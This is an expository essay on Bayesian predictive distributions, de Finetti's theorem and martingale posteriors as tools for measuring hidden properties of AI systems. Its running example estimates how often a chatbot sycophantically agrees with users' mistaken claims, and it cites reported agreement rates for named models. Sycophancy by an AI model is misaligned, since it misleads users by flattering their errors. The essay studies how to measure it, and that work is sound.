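# Predictive Distributions as a Measure of Uncertainty About Latent Properties of AI Systems

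## What it means to be uncertain about a hidden property

A latent property is a feature of a system that observers cannot see directly and must infer from what the system does, such as a student's grasp of decimals or a patient's state of mind. Some latent properties of artificial intelligence (AI) models are capabilities, such as skill at a certain kind of programming task. Others are what Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call propensities, or systematic tendencies to behave in a particular way. Examples include stereotyping, toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Developers, buyers and regulators care about these properties, but the evidence for them is always a finite set of answers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions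 for AI, is an inference about capability, although people often present it as a direct measurement. They add that this inference already presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable.

Inferring a hidden property from a limited number of answers always leaves uncertainty, and statisticians disagree about how to express it. One tradition, which goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, uses predictive distributions, which are probabilities for answers the system has not yet given. Other statisticians assign probabilities to the property itself, or use neither and rely on the random choice of test questions.

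### Twenty prompts, six agreements

An evaluator gives an AI model 20 prompts, each containing a user's mistaken claim. The model agrees with the claim in 6 cases and corrects the user in the other 14. The hidden property is the model's long-run rate of agreement, θ (theta), which is the share of such claims the model would agree with if testing continued forever.

These numbers are realistic. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a user's stated wrong opinion flipped the answer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older open model, on 32.8% of the eligible questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test. Rates vary widely between models. When the user pushed back without giving any content, the rate was 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Small tests are also common. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025),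 a paper on error bars for AI tests, cites a mathematics benchmark with 15 problems and computes intervals for a tool-use benchmark with 20.

The raw share of agreements is 6/20, or 0.30, but this figure alone doesn't indicate how far θ might be from it. Bayesian statistics expresses that uncertainty through probabilities and updates them as data arrive, using four distributions.

The *prior* is the distribution the evaluator puts on θ before seeing any answers. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. It is Beta(1,1), a member of the Beta family, whose two parameters work like counts of agreements and corrections.

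The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed answers for each possible value of θ. For a particular sequence of 6 agreements and 14 corrections, it is θ⁶(1 − θ)¹⁴. The observed answers are about 22 times as probable when θ is 0.3 as when it is 0.1, and about 39 times as probable as when it is 0.6.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution of θ in light of the answers. With a uniform prior, the evaluator adds the observed counts to the prior's parameters and gets Beta(7,15), which has a mean of 7/22, or about 0.32, and a standard deviation of about 0.10. The mean is slightly above the raw 0.30 because the uniform prior acts like one extra agreement and one extra correction. A central interval from about 0.15 to 0.52 holds 95% of the probability, so after 20 prompts the model could still plausibly give in to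 anywhere from one in six mistaken users to one in two. The choice of prior also matters at this sample size. An evaluator who expected little sycophancy and started from Beta(1,9), with a mean of 0.10, would end up at Beta(7,23), with a mean of 0.23.

The *predictive distribution* gives the probabilities of answers not yet observed, given the ones observed so far. The evaluator computes it by averaging the forecasts implied by each value of θ, weighting each value by its posterior probability. Since the chance of agreement for a known θ is θ, the chance that the model agrees on the 21st prompt is the posterior mean of θ, 7/22.

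For two or more answers, however, the predictive distribution differs from what the evaluator would get by fixing θ at 7/22. The probability that the model agrees on both of the next two prompts is 7/22 × 8/23, or about 0.111, whereas squaring 7/22 gives about 0.101. The first figure is higher because agreement on the 21st prompt would be evidence of a higher θ and would raise the forecast for the 22nd. Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, interpret the predictive distribution as a learning rule that formalises how an observer learns about future events but need not describe the physical mechanism that generates them.

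### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more observations of the target system would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in answers that would remain however many the evaluator made. In the example, the spread of the posterior around 0.32 is epistemic. If the evaluator tested 1,000 prompts and saw 300 agreements, the posterior's standard deviation would fall from about 0.10 to about 0.014. But even an evaluator who knew that θ was exactly 0.3 could not tell whether the model would agree on the next prompt, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

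The share of predictive variance that is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing θ, depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. For the next answer alone (scored 1 for agreement and 0 for correction), the variance is about 0.217, of which only 0.009, or about 4%, is epistemic. For the number of agreements in the next 20 answers, the variance is about 7.9, of which 3.8, or about half, is epistemic. A forecast for a long series therefore reveals much more about how well the evaluator knows the property than a forecast for one answer does. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) illustrates this with a series of diagnostic conversations, distinguishing uncertainty about the patient's mental state from uncertainty about the patient's next answer.

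These figures are estimates. The aleatoric share depends on the true θ, which the evaluator does not know, so the calculation averages over the posterior instead. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) warns that this average can be a highly inaccurate estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. The paper also finds that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities.

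*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, gives a case in which accepted definitions contradict each other. Suppose an observer has narrowed θ down to two values, 0 and 1, so that the model either always agrees or never does. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the predictions for the next answer differ across the remaining values, which makes it maximal here. Others measure it by how far the set of possible values has shrunk, which makes it close to zero. Under the definition above, the uncertainty is epistemic and large, because one more answer would remove all of it.

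### What the evaluator assumes about the prompts

The calculation used only the counts, 6 agreements and 14 corrections, and not which prompts produced the agreements. This is legitimate if the evaluator regards the answers as exchangeable, meaning that the joint probability of a series of answers does not depend on their order. With a uniform prior, every ordering of 6 agreements and 14 corrections has the same probability, 1 in 813,960.

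Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If the evaluator treated the answers as independent, the first 20 would carry no information about the 21st, and the forecast would stay at 1/2, where the uniform prior put it. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as answers that are independent given an unknown rate, which is what the calculation assumed. Fortini and Petrone stress that exchangeability describes an observer's information, not a physical feature of the process. In their example, an urn holds balls of two colours in a fixed but unknown proportion. Nobody chose the proportion at random, but an observer who sees no information in the order of the draws can still treat them as exchangeable.

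An evaluator who treats the 20 prompts as exchangeable claims to have no advance reason to think agreement more likely on prompt 3 than on prompt 17. Extending the forecast to the 21st prompt requires the same claim about future prompts. Either claim can be wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test of 11 wordings of a user's challenge, from "Are you sure?" to an order to correct the answer immediately. More aggressive wordings made agreement more likely. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open-weight models eight versions of each social situation. Requests for validation and signs of emotional distress often increased sycophancy compared with a neutral version, while an instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it.

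Suppose that ten of the evaluator's prompts are aggressive and ten are mild, and that the model agreed on five of the aggressive prompts and one of the mild ones. With a separate uniform prior for each group, the forecast probability of agreement is 1/2 for the next aggressive prompt and 1/6 for the next mild one. The pooled forecast of 7/22 would be reasonable only for a prompt drawn from an even mixture of the two groups. An evaluator who knows the prompt's wording in advance has no reason to ignore it, so it would be more defensible to treat the answers as exchangeable within each group but not across groups.

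The phrase "long-run rate" is also ambiguous, because the long run could consist of new prompts or of repeated answers to the same 20. *New Report* (February 2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty about generalised accuracy is larger because it includes chance variation in which questions were selected for the test. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats the set of prompts as fixed and gives each prompt its own rate with its own Beta prior. The evaluator then estimates each rate from several answers to that prompt. In the 6-in-20 example, θ is a rate over the wider population, and the model answers each prompt once.

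This choice affects what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. NIST reports that a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the tables task, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more between questions. Much of the apparent noise on that task would therefore disappear for an evaluator who took account of which question came next. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss to make the general argument. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, although people normally regard it as purely random. The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is therefore clear only within a chosen model of analysis.

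### The target system and the predictor

The target system is the AI model, person or object whose latent property the evaluator wants to measure. The predictor is the statistical or language model that forecasts the target's answers. In the running example, the predictor is a formula that turns two counts into a probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) distinguishes a predictor in this sense from the wider prediction method, which includes the choice of what to feed into the predictor. In the example, the evaluator chose to reduce 20 conversations to the counts 6 and 14 and discard their wording.

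A predictor can also be a language model. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained one to forecast the answers of survey respondents and mathematics students, as well as answers about the hidden object in the game of twenty questions. If the target is also an AI model, its uncertainty is easy to confuse with the predictor's. For example, a target might agree with mistaken users at random, exactly half of the time. After thousands of prompts, an evaluator would know this rate almost perfectly but still couldn't predict each answer. Conversely, a target might give 99% probability to its own wording every time it agrees with a user, while an evaluator who has seen 20 answers still knows θ only roughly.

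An evaluator's uncertainty about how often a chatbot gives in to its users is different from the chatbot's uncertainty about the world or about its own answer, which much of the literature describes in the same words. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the uncertainty in a model's whole distribution over candidate answers, such as Paris, Lyon and Toulouse for the capital of France, from its confidence in one of them. Kirchhof and colleagues review methods that help users decide which of a chatbot's statements to trust. Knowledge of the world does not settle the evaluator's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues point out that the general knowledge a language model acquires in training cannot directly reduce uncertainty about a new individual on whom it has little information.

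### How to score a forecast

An evaluator can check a predictive distribution against the model's answers, but cannot check a posterior against the true θ because θ stays hidden. Log loss, where lower is better, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the answer that occurred. With a forecast of 7/22 and natural logarithms, the loss is 1.15 if the model agrees and 0.38 if it corrects the user, while a forecast of 1/2 gives 0.69 either way. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) defines as one whose expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution. A predictor therefore can't expect to lower its loss by reporting probabilities that differ from its beliefs. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that log loss is infinite when a forecast of 0 or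 1 turns out wrong. An evaluator who saw no agreements in 20 prompts and forecast a probability of zero would incur that infinite loss if the model then agreed, whereas the uniform prior would give a forecast of 1/22 and a loss of 3.09.

A predictor is calibrated if its forecast probabilities match the frequencies of events. In Höltgen's illustration, about 60 of 100 events given a probability of 0.6 should occur. A calibrated forecast is not necessarily informative. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a huge, vague interval can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Similarly, a predictor that gave every AI model a 0.3 chance of agreeing would be calibrated across a population of models that agree 30% of the time on average, but it would not distinguish a model that agrees 5% of the time from one that agrees 60% of the time. Log loss rewards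 predictors that make this distinction.

### Three positions

On the predictive view, which Ye and Namkoong adopt from de Finetti, uncertainty about a latent property is uncertainty about answers not yet seen. The evaluator should therefore model those answers and not put a prior on the property itself. Defenders of explicit priors say the evaluator should name the property, model how it produces answers, as item response models do, and put a probability distribution directly on it before seeing any answers. Defenders of sampling guarantees say the evaluator should draw prompts at random from a defined population and report an interval for the true rate. The method used should produce intervals that contain that rate in, say, 95% of repeated samples, regardless of prior beliefs.

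## The predictive view: a hidden property as data not yet seen

De Finetti held that probability statements should concern only events that someone could observe. An evaluator can bet on whether a chatbot will agree with the next mistaken user, because the chatbot's answer settles the bet, but no observation settles a bet on the hidden rate θ. De Finetti considered such parameters "metaphysical" and used them only as a step between past observations and forecasts of new ones.

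*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) adds that uncertainty about θ comes from missing data. An evaluator who had every answer the model would ever give could count the agreements and know θ exactly, so the evaluator is unsure of θ only because most of those answers are missing. A prior on θ expresses this uncertainty without showing its source, whereas a forecast of the missing answers addresses the source directly. With a forecast, the evaluator also no longer has to invent distributions for parameters that may mean nothing outside a formula, and can base inference on any good forecasting method, including methods from machine learning.

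Within this tradition, the statistician Seymour Geisser called parameters "artificial constructs" and thought predicting observable quantities was far more important than estimating parameters. Fong and colleagues, by contrast, use forecasts to infer parameters. Their version suits the evaluator in the running example, who wants to know how sycophantic the model is and has little interest in the 21st answer for its own sake.

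### Why the complete series determines the hidden rate

The mathematical basis is de Finetti's theorem, which he published in 1937. Shirvaikar (2025), in *Prediction-powered machine learning for model selection and uncertainty*, gives the version for yes-or-no observations. Suppose an evaluator regards an infinite series of answers as exchangeable. Then there is exactly one distribution Π on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular series of n answers containing a agreements has probability

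∫ θᵃ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵃ dΠ(θ).

A Bayesian with the prior Π would do the same calculation, but this evaluator never chose a prior. Π follows from the probabilities the evaluator gives to series of answers, provided those probabilities don't depend on the order of the answers. The theorem also shows that, with probability one, the running share of agreements converges to a limit. θ is that limit, and Π is the evaluator's distribution for it.

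*Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) gives a simple example. Someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin repeatedly. As the number of tosses goes to infinity, the share of heads tends to 0.75 or 0.25, so for an observer who doesn't know which coin it is, Π puts half its weight on each value.

In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to observations of almost any kind. If a chatbot can agree, correct the user or change the subject, a distribution F over the possible answers replaces the single rate θ. Fortini and Petrone state the general result that the observed frequencies converge to F and that the prior is the evaluator's distribution for that limit.

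The latent quantity θ is therefore a function of the infinite series, which *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes as θ = f(Y₁, Y₂, …). For yes-or-no answers, f is the long-run share of yes answers. Two evaluators with different priors would compute the same θ from the same complete series. An evaluator who simulates the rest of the series from the predictive distribution and then applies f has in effect drawn a value of θ from the posterior.

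The theorem requires an infinite series. Suppose a box holds one slip marked "agree" and one marked "not", and someone draws both without putting the first back. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but they never match. No hidden rate could produce this, because two independent draws that each give "agree" with probability θ match with probability θ² + (1 − θ)², which is never below one half. For finite series the theorem holds only approximately, and the approximation is good when the series is a small part of a much longer one.

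### Simulating the missing answers

Joseph Doob proved a result in 1949 that turns this idea into a procedure. Suppose that θ is drawn from a prior, and that the answers are then drawn from a distribution that differs for each value of θ. As answers accumulate, the posterior mean of θ converges to θ with probability one. The proof uses the fact that the posterior mean is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the answers so far, equals its current value. This holds because an evaluator who expected the next answer to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already.

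The evaluator can therefore draw a value from the posterior either directly or by simulating answers one after another from the predictive distribution and taking the value at which the posterior mean settles. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a true mean of 2. With a prior centred on 0, the posterior had a mean of 1.84 and a variance of 1/11. They simulated 1,000 more observations along each of many paths, and the distribution of the final posterior means closely matched that posterior.

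Doob's "probability one" is a probability under the evaluator's model, so the theorem shows that a Bayesian's posterior and forecasts are consistent with each other, but not that either matches the system under test. Fong and colleagues also softened their reading of the theorem. In the preprint, they call uncertainty about the parameter and uncertainty about the observations "one and the same", but in the 2023 version they describe the first as a consequence of the second.

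Their main step is to keep the simulation and drop the requirement that the forecasts come from a prior. They call the procedure predictive resampling:

1. Choose a predictive rule, which turns any series of answers into probabilities for the next one, and apply it to the observed answers.
2. Draw one simulated answer from those probabilities.
3. Add it to the data as if the target system had given it, and update the forecast.
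4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the series is very long.
5. Compute the quantity of interest from the whole series, observed and simulated.
6. Go back to the observed answers and start again, many times over.

The values from step 5 form the martingale posterior. If the rule in step 1 comes from a prior and a likelihood, and the quantity of interest is the model's parameter, this is the ordinary posterior. Otherwise it is a new kind of posterior. The quantity in step 5 can be anything that complete data would determine, such as a median or the best-fitting parameter of a model that is not assumed to be exactly right.

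Statisticians now treat the predictive rule as replaceable. In *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation*, Li and Wade (2026) use predictive resampling to express uncertainty about how data divide into clusters. They note that a neural network or a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could replace the formula that produces their forecasts.

### The running example as an urn

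With a uniform prior, an evaluator could do predictive resampling for the 20 prompts by hand. The evaluator would put 7 balls marked "agree" and 15 marked "not" in an urn, one for each of the 6 agreements and 14 corrections, plus one of each kind for the prior. They would then repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same kind.

The first draw is an agreement with probability 7/22, the same forecast as before. If it is an agreement, the urn then holds 8 and 15 balls and the next forecast is 8/23. If not, it holds 7 and 16 and the next forecast is 7/23. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is

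7/22 × 8/23 + 15/22 × 7/23 = 7/22,

so the forecast is a martingale. Each new ball is a smaller fraction of the urn than the one before, and the share of "agree" balls gradually stops moving. It stops at a different value in every run.

The distribution of those values follows from de Finetti's theorem. The series "agree, agree, not" has probability (7 × 8 × 15)/(22 × 23 × 24), and so does any other order of two agreements and one correction, because changing the order of the draws only reorders the factors in the numerator. The draws are therefore exchangeable. Their probabilities match the formula above when Π is Beta(7,15), so the limiting share follows Beta(7,15). This is the same posterior that Bayes' rule gave, but here we derived it from the urn without specifying a distribution on θ.

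A simulation has to stop after a finite number of draws. After m draws, the share of "agree" balls has m/(22 + m) of its final variance, which is 82% after 100 draws and 98% after 1,000. Stopping too early makes the evaluator look more certain than the data allow, and larger real samples need longer simulations. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026), a paper on models for data about directions, tested this with 500 observations and 1,000 simulated steps. The intervals were about 18% shorter than those from a corrected method, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% to 89% of the time. The urn formula predicts the same shortening, since the square root of the variance share is √(1000/1500), or about 0.816.

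If the population really is finite, it is correct to stop the simulation early. Suppose the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of 100 prompts and has tested 20 of them. When the other 80 are simulated, the share of agreements in the full set has a standard deviation of 0.088, compared with 0.097 for the long-run rate.

### Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap

An evaluator who objects to the two extra balls can start the urn with only the observed 6 and 14. The limiting share then follows Beta(6,14), with a mean of exactly 0.30 and a central 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.51. This is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. Under its predictive rule, the next answer is a copy of one of the answers so far, each with equal probability. Rubin described the method using random weights. If the 20 answers receive positive weights drawn uniformly from all sets of weights that sum to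 1, the total weight on the 6 agreements also follows Beta(6,14).

Bradley Efron's older bootstrap also redraws the observed answers, but it draws only 20 at a time and never adds them to the urn. It shows how the estimate would vary if the evaluator repeated the test, whereas Rubin's version shows where θ might lie given the one test that was run. In this example the standard deviations are almost equal, at 0.102 for Efron's and 0.100 for Rubin's.

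Draper and Guo (2023), in *Contribution to the discussion of "Martingale posterior distributions"*, argue that the resemblance arises because Efron's bootstrap is approximately a form of Bayesian inference with a prior that carries almost no information, and that the approximation is good with as few as 25 observations. They also point out that the idea of a quantity fixed by the complete data was already central to a 1922 paper by R. A. Fisher.

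The drawback of this simplicity is that any kind of answer that has not yet occurred gets a probability of zero, so an urn with no "agree" balls would never produce one.

### Forecasts that do not drift

Fully exchangeable rules are hard to construct. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions a rule must meet. The forecast must not depend on the order of past answers, and swapping the next two answers must not change their joint forecast. Many practical forecasting methods fail at least one of these conditions.

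Patrizia Berti, Luca Pratelli and Pietro Rigo studied a weaker condition in 2004. A series is conditionally identically distributed if, given the answers so far, every future answer has the same forecast as the next one. In the running example, the forecasts for the 21st, 22nd and 500th prompts would all be 7/22. Equivalently, the forecast is a martingale, meaning that it has no tendency to rise or fall. Every exchangeable series meets this condition, but so do some series that are not exchangeable. If the evaluator adds one ball after the first draw, ten after the second and one after each later draw, the forecast is still a martingale. But "agree, agree, not" now has a probability of 0.050 and "not, agree, agree" a probability of 0.107, so the series is not exchangeable.

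Fong and colleagues rely on this weaker condition because it guarantees the properties that predictive resampling needs. The forecasts converge, the simulated frequencies converge to the same limit, and the limit's average over many runs equals the evaluator's initial forecast. The simulation therefore shows the spread of the evaluator's uncertainty without shifting the estimate. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo also showed that series meeting this condition become exchangeable in the long run.

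A rule that breaks the condition can lead to badly wrong conclusions about θ even when its next forecast looks sensible. For example, a cautious evaluator might always forecast halfway between the observed share and 0.5. After 6 agreements in 20, the forecast is 0.40. After one simulated answer, it becomes 0.417 or 0.393, which averages slightly more than 0.40. This upward drift continues until the share reaches 0.5, where every long simulation ends. The evaluator would appear certain that θ is 0.5, even though the data show a rate of 0.30 and leave wide uncertainty.

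This rule depends only on the counts, so a rule can ignore the order of past answers and still drift. Mittal and colleagues prove the same about neural networks whose designers built them to ignore order and assumed this made them exchangeable. This is one reason researchers test language models for the martingale property directly.

### Two coins

Step 4 of the procedure calls for a long series, and an example from Mittal and colleagues shows why a single forecast is not enough. Coin A is known to be fair, while coin B is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for coin A and entirely epistemic for coin B, but the probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, so a one-toss forecast cannot distinguish them. Forecasts of two tosses can, because two tosses of coin A agree with probability 50% and two tosses of coin B always agree. In a long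 simulation, the share of heads tends to 0.5 in every run for coin A, whereas for coin B it is 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half.

The difference matters for decisions. Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible in ten tosses and can choose the coin each time. Tossing only coin A gives five heads on average. Starting with coin B and switching to coin A if the first toss is tails gives 7.25, because one toss reveals everything about coin B. Someone who used only one-step forecasts would see no reason to prefer either coin for the first toss.

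Mittal and colleagues also prove how much information a one-step method loses. Such a method forecasts several answers by multiplying their separate probabilities, as if they were independent. For coin B it gives "heads, heads" a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, which raises the log loss for the pair from 0.69 to 1.39. In general, the expected extra loss equals the mutual information among the future answers, which measures how much they reveal about one another. In their experiments on artificial data, simulating several steps ahead reduced the reward lost through poor choices between two uncertain options by up to 60%. It also reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many labelled examples when the model could choose which ones to label.

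### Does the predictive rule smuggle in a prior?

Critics in the published discussion of Fong and colleagues' paper questioned whether the method avoids priors. Rossell, in *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, points out that dividing a posterior by its likelihood recovers a prior, although Fong and colleagues never claimed otherwise. For the urn that starts with 6 and 14 balls, this gives a prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which rises without limit near 0 and 1. An evaluator who used the Bayesian bootstrap to avoid assumptions would therefore have assumed that the model probably agrees almost always or almost never. In a simulated example of Rossell's, the true rate was 0.5 and the implied prior similarly put little weight near it. In other cases the implied prior depends on the data, so beliefs no longer update consistently as evidence arrives.

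Fong and colleagues accept that choosing a predictive rule is subjective, but consider it no more so than choosing a likelihood, which Bayesians have to do anyway. The choice also concerns things that people can observe. Shirvaikar cites Stephen Stigler's work on how Thomas Bayes defended the uniform prior in the eighteenth century. Bayes assumed that every possible count was equally likely before any data, rather than appealing to ignorance about the rate θ. For 20 prompts, this gives each number of agreements from 0 to 20 a probability of 1/21. The standard complaint about uniform priors is that a uniform distribution on θ is not uniform on other scales, such as the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)). Bayes's assumption about counts avoids much of that difficulty because it involves no scale for θ.

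Rossell doubts that forecasts are generally easier to specify. In regression, a prior on the parameters implies a prior on R², the share of variation the model explains. He finds that many people can judge R² more easily than a predictive distribution.

De Finetti's theorem lets the evaluator begin with forecasts, but it also assigns exactly one prior to every exchangeable rule, so an evaluator who uses such a rule has a prior even if nobody writes it down. The predictive view changes the kind of statement the evaluator has to defend.

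That defence has to cover more than the next forecast. If we start again with 7 and 15 balls but return each ball with two more of its kind, the next forecast is still 7/22, the draws are still exchangeable, and the forecast is still a martingale. The limiting share, however, follows Beta(3.5, 7.5), with a standard deviation of 0.134 instead of 0.097. How strongly forecasts respond to new answers determines the uncertainty, a connection that Fortini and Petrone derive in general form. In this case the evaluator could object that simulated answers count for twice as much as real ones, but the right response is harder to judge with more elaborate rules. Fong and colleagues first tried a rule from earlier work in which the i-th observation had weight 1/(i + 1). It estimated distributions well but gave too little uncertainty in resampling, so they replaced it with a rule whose weights approach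 twice that size. They had a theoretical derivation for the new weights, but their experience with the first rule shows that a rule can forecast well and still give the wrong amount of uncertainty.

Rossell also questions the premise that complete data leave no uncertainty. If a regression gains new terms as data arrive, so that its parameters always far outnumber the observations, they remain uncertain no matter how much data arrives. Doob's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the observations are enough to distinguish different parameter values.

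### Do the intervals contain the truth?

The other main objection is that the predictive approach has no built-in guarantee of coverage, the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value. This is because it holds the observed answers fixed and never considers other samples that might have occurred. In 2021, Fong and colleagues described the effect of a wrong predictive rule as an open question.

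*Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) shows that coverage depends on the ratio between the variance that the simulation generates and the variance that the estimate would have across repeated samples. If the predictive rule describes the data correctly and meets some technical conditions, the two variances are equal and 95% intervals have 95% coverage in large samples. In one test, the rule gave future observations half their real variance. The theoretical coverage was then about 83%, and coverage in the simulations was between 77% and 86%.

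Ordinary Bayesian inference has the same weakness. Wang, Fong and Frazier ran a regression with 250 observations and 200 coefficients. The noise varied, but the rule assumed it was constant. For the nonzero coefficients, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 78.5% of the time with predictive resampling and 78.7% with the standard Bayesian posterior. The objection therefore applies to wrong models of either kind and gives an evaluator no reason to prefer an explicit prior.

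Their remedy is bagging, which combines results from many resampled datasets. Instead of starting 1,000 simulations from the observed data, they start 20 from each of 50 samples drawn from the data with replacement. The differences between those samples add the variation that a faulty rule leaves out. In the regression, coverage for the same coefficients rose to 92.4%, but the intervals became almost four times as long. When the rule is correct, bagging doubles the variance for no benefit. Bagging guarantees at least the stated coverage only in large samples and only for the value the rule converges to, so it cannot correct a rule that converges to the wrong value.

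The urn model does fairly well by this standard. For yes-or-no answers the rate fixes the variance, so if the evaluator draws prompts independently at random, the model's intervals have approximately the right coverage in large samples. They would not if the 20 prompts were five scenarios in four wordings each, and the AI system always responded the same way within a scenario. There would then be only five independent pieces of evidence instead of 20, and the intervals would be about half as wide as they should be. Bagging single answers would fail for the same reason, so the evaluator would have to resample whole scenarios.

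## Learning to predict a new system's answers from earlier ones

The urn in the running example is a hand-written predictive rule. It has to start with some number of balls, and the evaluator can't determine that number from the 20 answers. An evaluator who has also tested earlier chatbots can instead learn the rule from those chatbots' answers. In 2024, Ye and Namkoong proposed doing this with a sequence model, a neural network trained to predict the next item in a series. The model then replaces the urn in predictive resampling.

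### Fitting a prior without writing one down

Suppose the evaluator gave two prompts to each of 100 earlier chatbots. Ten agreed with the user both times, 20 agreed once and 70 never agreed. The evaluator then looks for the urn whose forecasts would have had the lowest total log loss on these records, allowing fractions of a ball. That urn starts with 1/3 of an "agree" ball and 4/3 of a "not" ball. Its first forecast is 0.2, the share of agreements in the records. The forecast rises to 0.5 after one agreement and falls to 0.125 after one correction. For the new chatbot, which agreed 6 times in 20, the forecast is 0.29.

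By de Finetti's theorem, this urn has a prior, Beta(1/3, 4/3), under which most chatbots rarely agree and a few agree often. This prior came from minimising prediction loss, not from the evaluator's choice. In empirical Bayes, statisticians pick the prior that makes past data most probable. Ye and Namkoong point out that ordinary training of a sequence model does the same thing. The log loss on a whole history is the sum of the losses on its answers, each predicted from the earlier ones, so a network that lowers this sum raises the probability it gives to the whole history.

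The records also show how strongly the forecasts should respond to new answers, which an evaluator with a single test cannot judge. An urn with ten times as many balls of each kind would give the same first forecast of 0.2, but the forecast would rise only to 0.245 after an agreement. Its loss on the second answers would be higher, because half of the chatbots that agreed the first time agreed again.

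Two answers per chatbot can determine only the mean and spread of the prior, and the rest of its shape comes from assuming an urn. More generally, the probability of a series of T yes-or-no answers depends on the prior only through its first T moments, so longer histories determine more of it. Length had a large effect in Ye and Namkoong's experiments, which used artificial regression data with a known exact posterior. They compared the simulated posterior with the exact one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With one input variable, the divergence was 10.7 after training on series of 2 observations, 0.083 with series of 8 and 0.023 with series of 128. With eight input variables, it was 6.2 at length 8 and 0.19 at length 128. These figures are for a small network designed to treat observations as exchangeable.

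After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and predictive resampling works as it did with the urn. The network repeatedly extends the new system's answers into a long series, and the evaluator averages the quantity of interest over each series. The percentiles of these averages give an interval.

### What a low prediction loss guarantees

Ye and Namkoong argue that prediction loss is the right way to check the quality of a learned rule, partly because anyone can compute it by hiding some answers and having the network predict them.

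The first result concerns a system whose behaviour differs from what the training data suggested. If the network's forecasts are exchangeable, they correspond to some prior, and the extra loss caused by a poor prior grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. For example, the urn with a uniform prior has a total loss of 13.6 on 6 agreements in 20, which is 1.4 more than the 12.2 for a forecaster who said 0.3 throughout. On 300 agreements in 1,000, the excess is 3.3, or about 0.003 per answer. The result requires the implied prior to put some weight near the truth, and the less weight it puts there, the longer the network takes to recover. It also guarantees only the best forecast that the network's implied family of distributions can express.

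The second result is that, for a bounded quantity of interest such as a rate, the error in the simulated long-run value is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between the true and learned limiting distributions. That divergence equals the network's long-run log loss minus the lowest achievable loss.

The square root makes this guarantee weaker than it sounds. If the true rate of agreement is 0.30 and the network's forecasts settle at 0.35, the forecasts are off by five percentage points, but the expected loss is 0.6165 per answer, less than 1% above the minimum of 0.6109. The evaluator can't measure this excess directly, because the minimum depends on how noisy the system is, which is unknown. Comparing two networks' losses shows which one is better, but not how close either is to the minimum.

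The theory also assumes that both the real answers and the network's forecasts meet Berti, Pratelli and Rigo's no-drift condition. Ye and Namkoong acknowledge that their networks can be exchangeable only over finite series, that their proofs don't account for the resulting error, and that all their experiments use synthetic data. They call their contribution conceptual and their main observation "tautological", since it restates de Finetti.

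### From repeated answers to different questions

Real evaluations rarely consist of interchangeable prompts. Wang, Namkoong and colleagues adapted the approach to questions in ordinary language. Their setup has a latent entity U, such as a student's skills. An evaluator asks a question X and receives an answer Y, drawn from an unknown distribution that depends on both X and U. After several rounds, the evaluator wants to use the history of question–answer pairs to predict the entity's answers to new questions.

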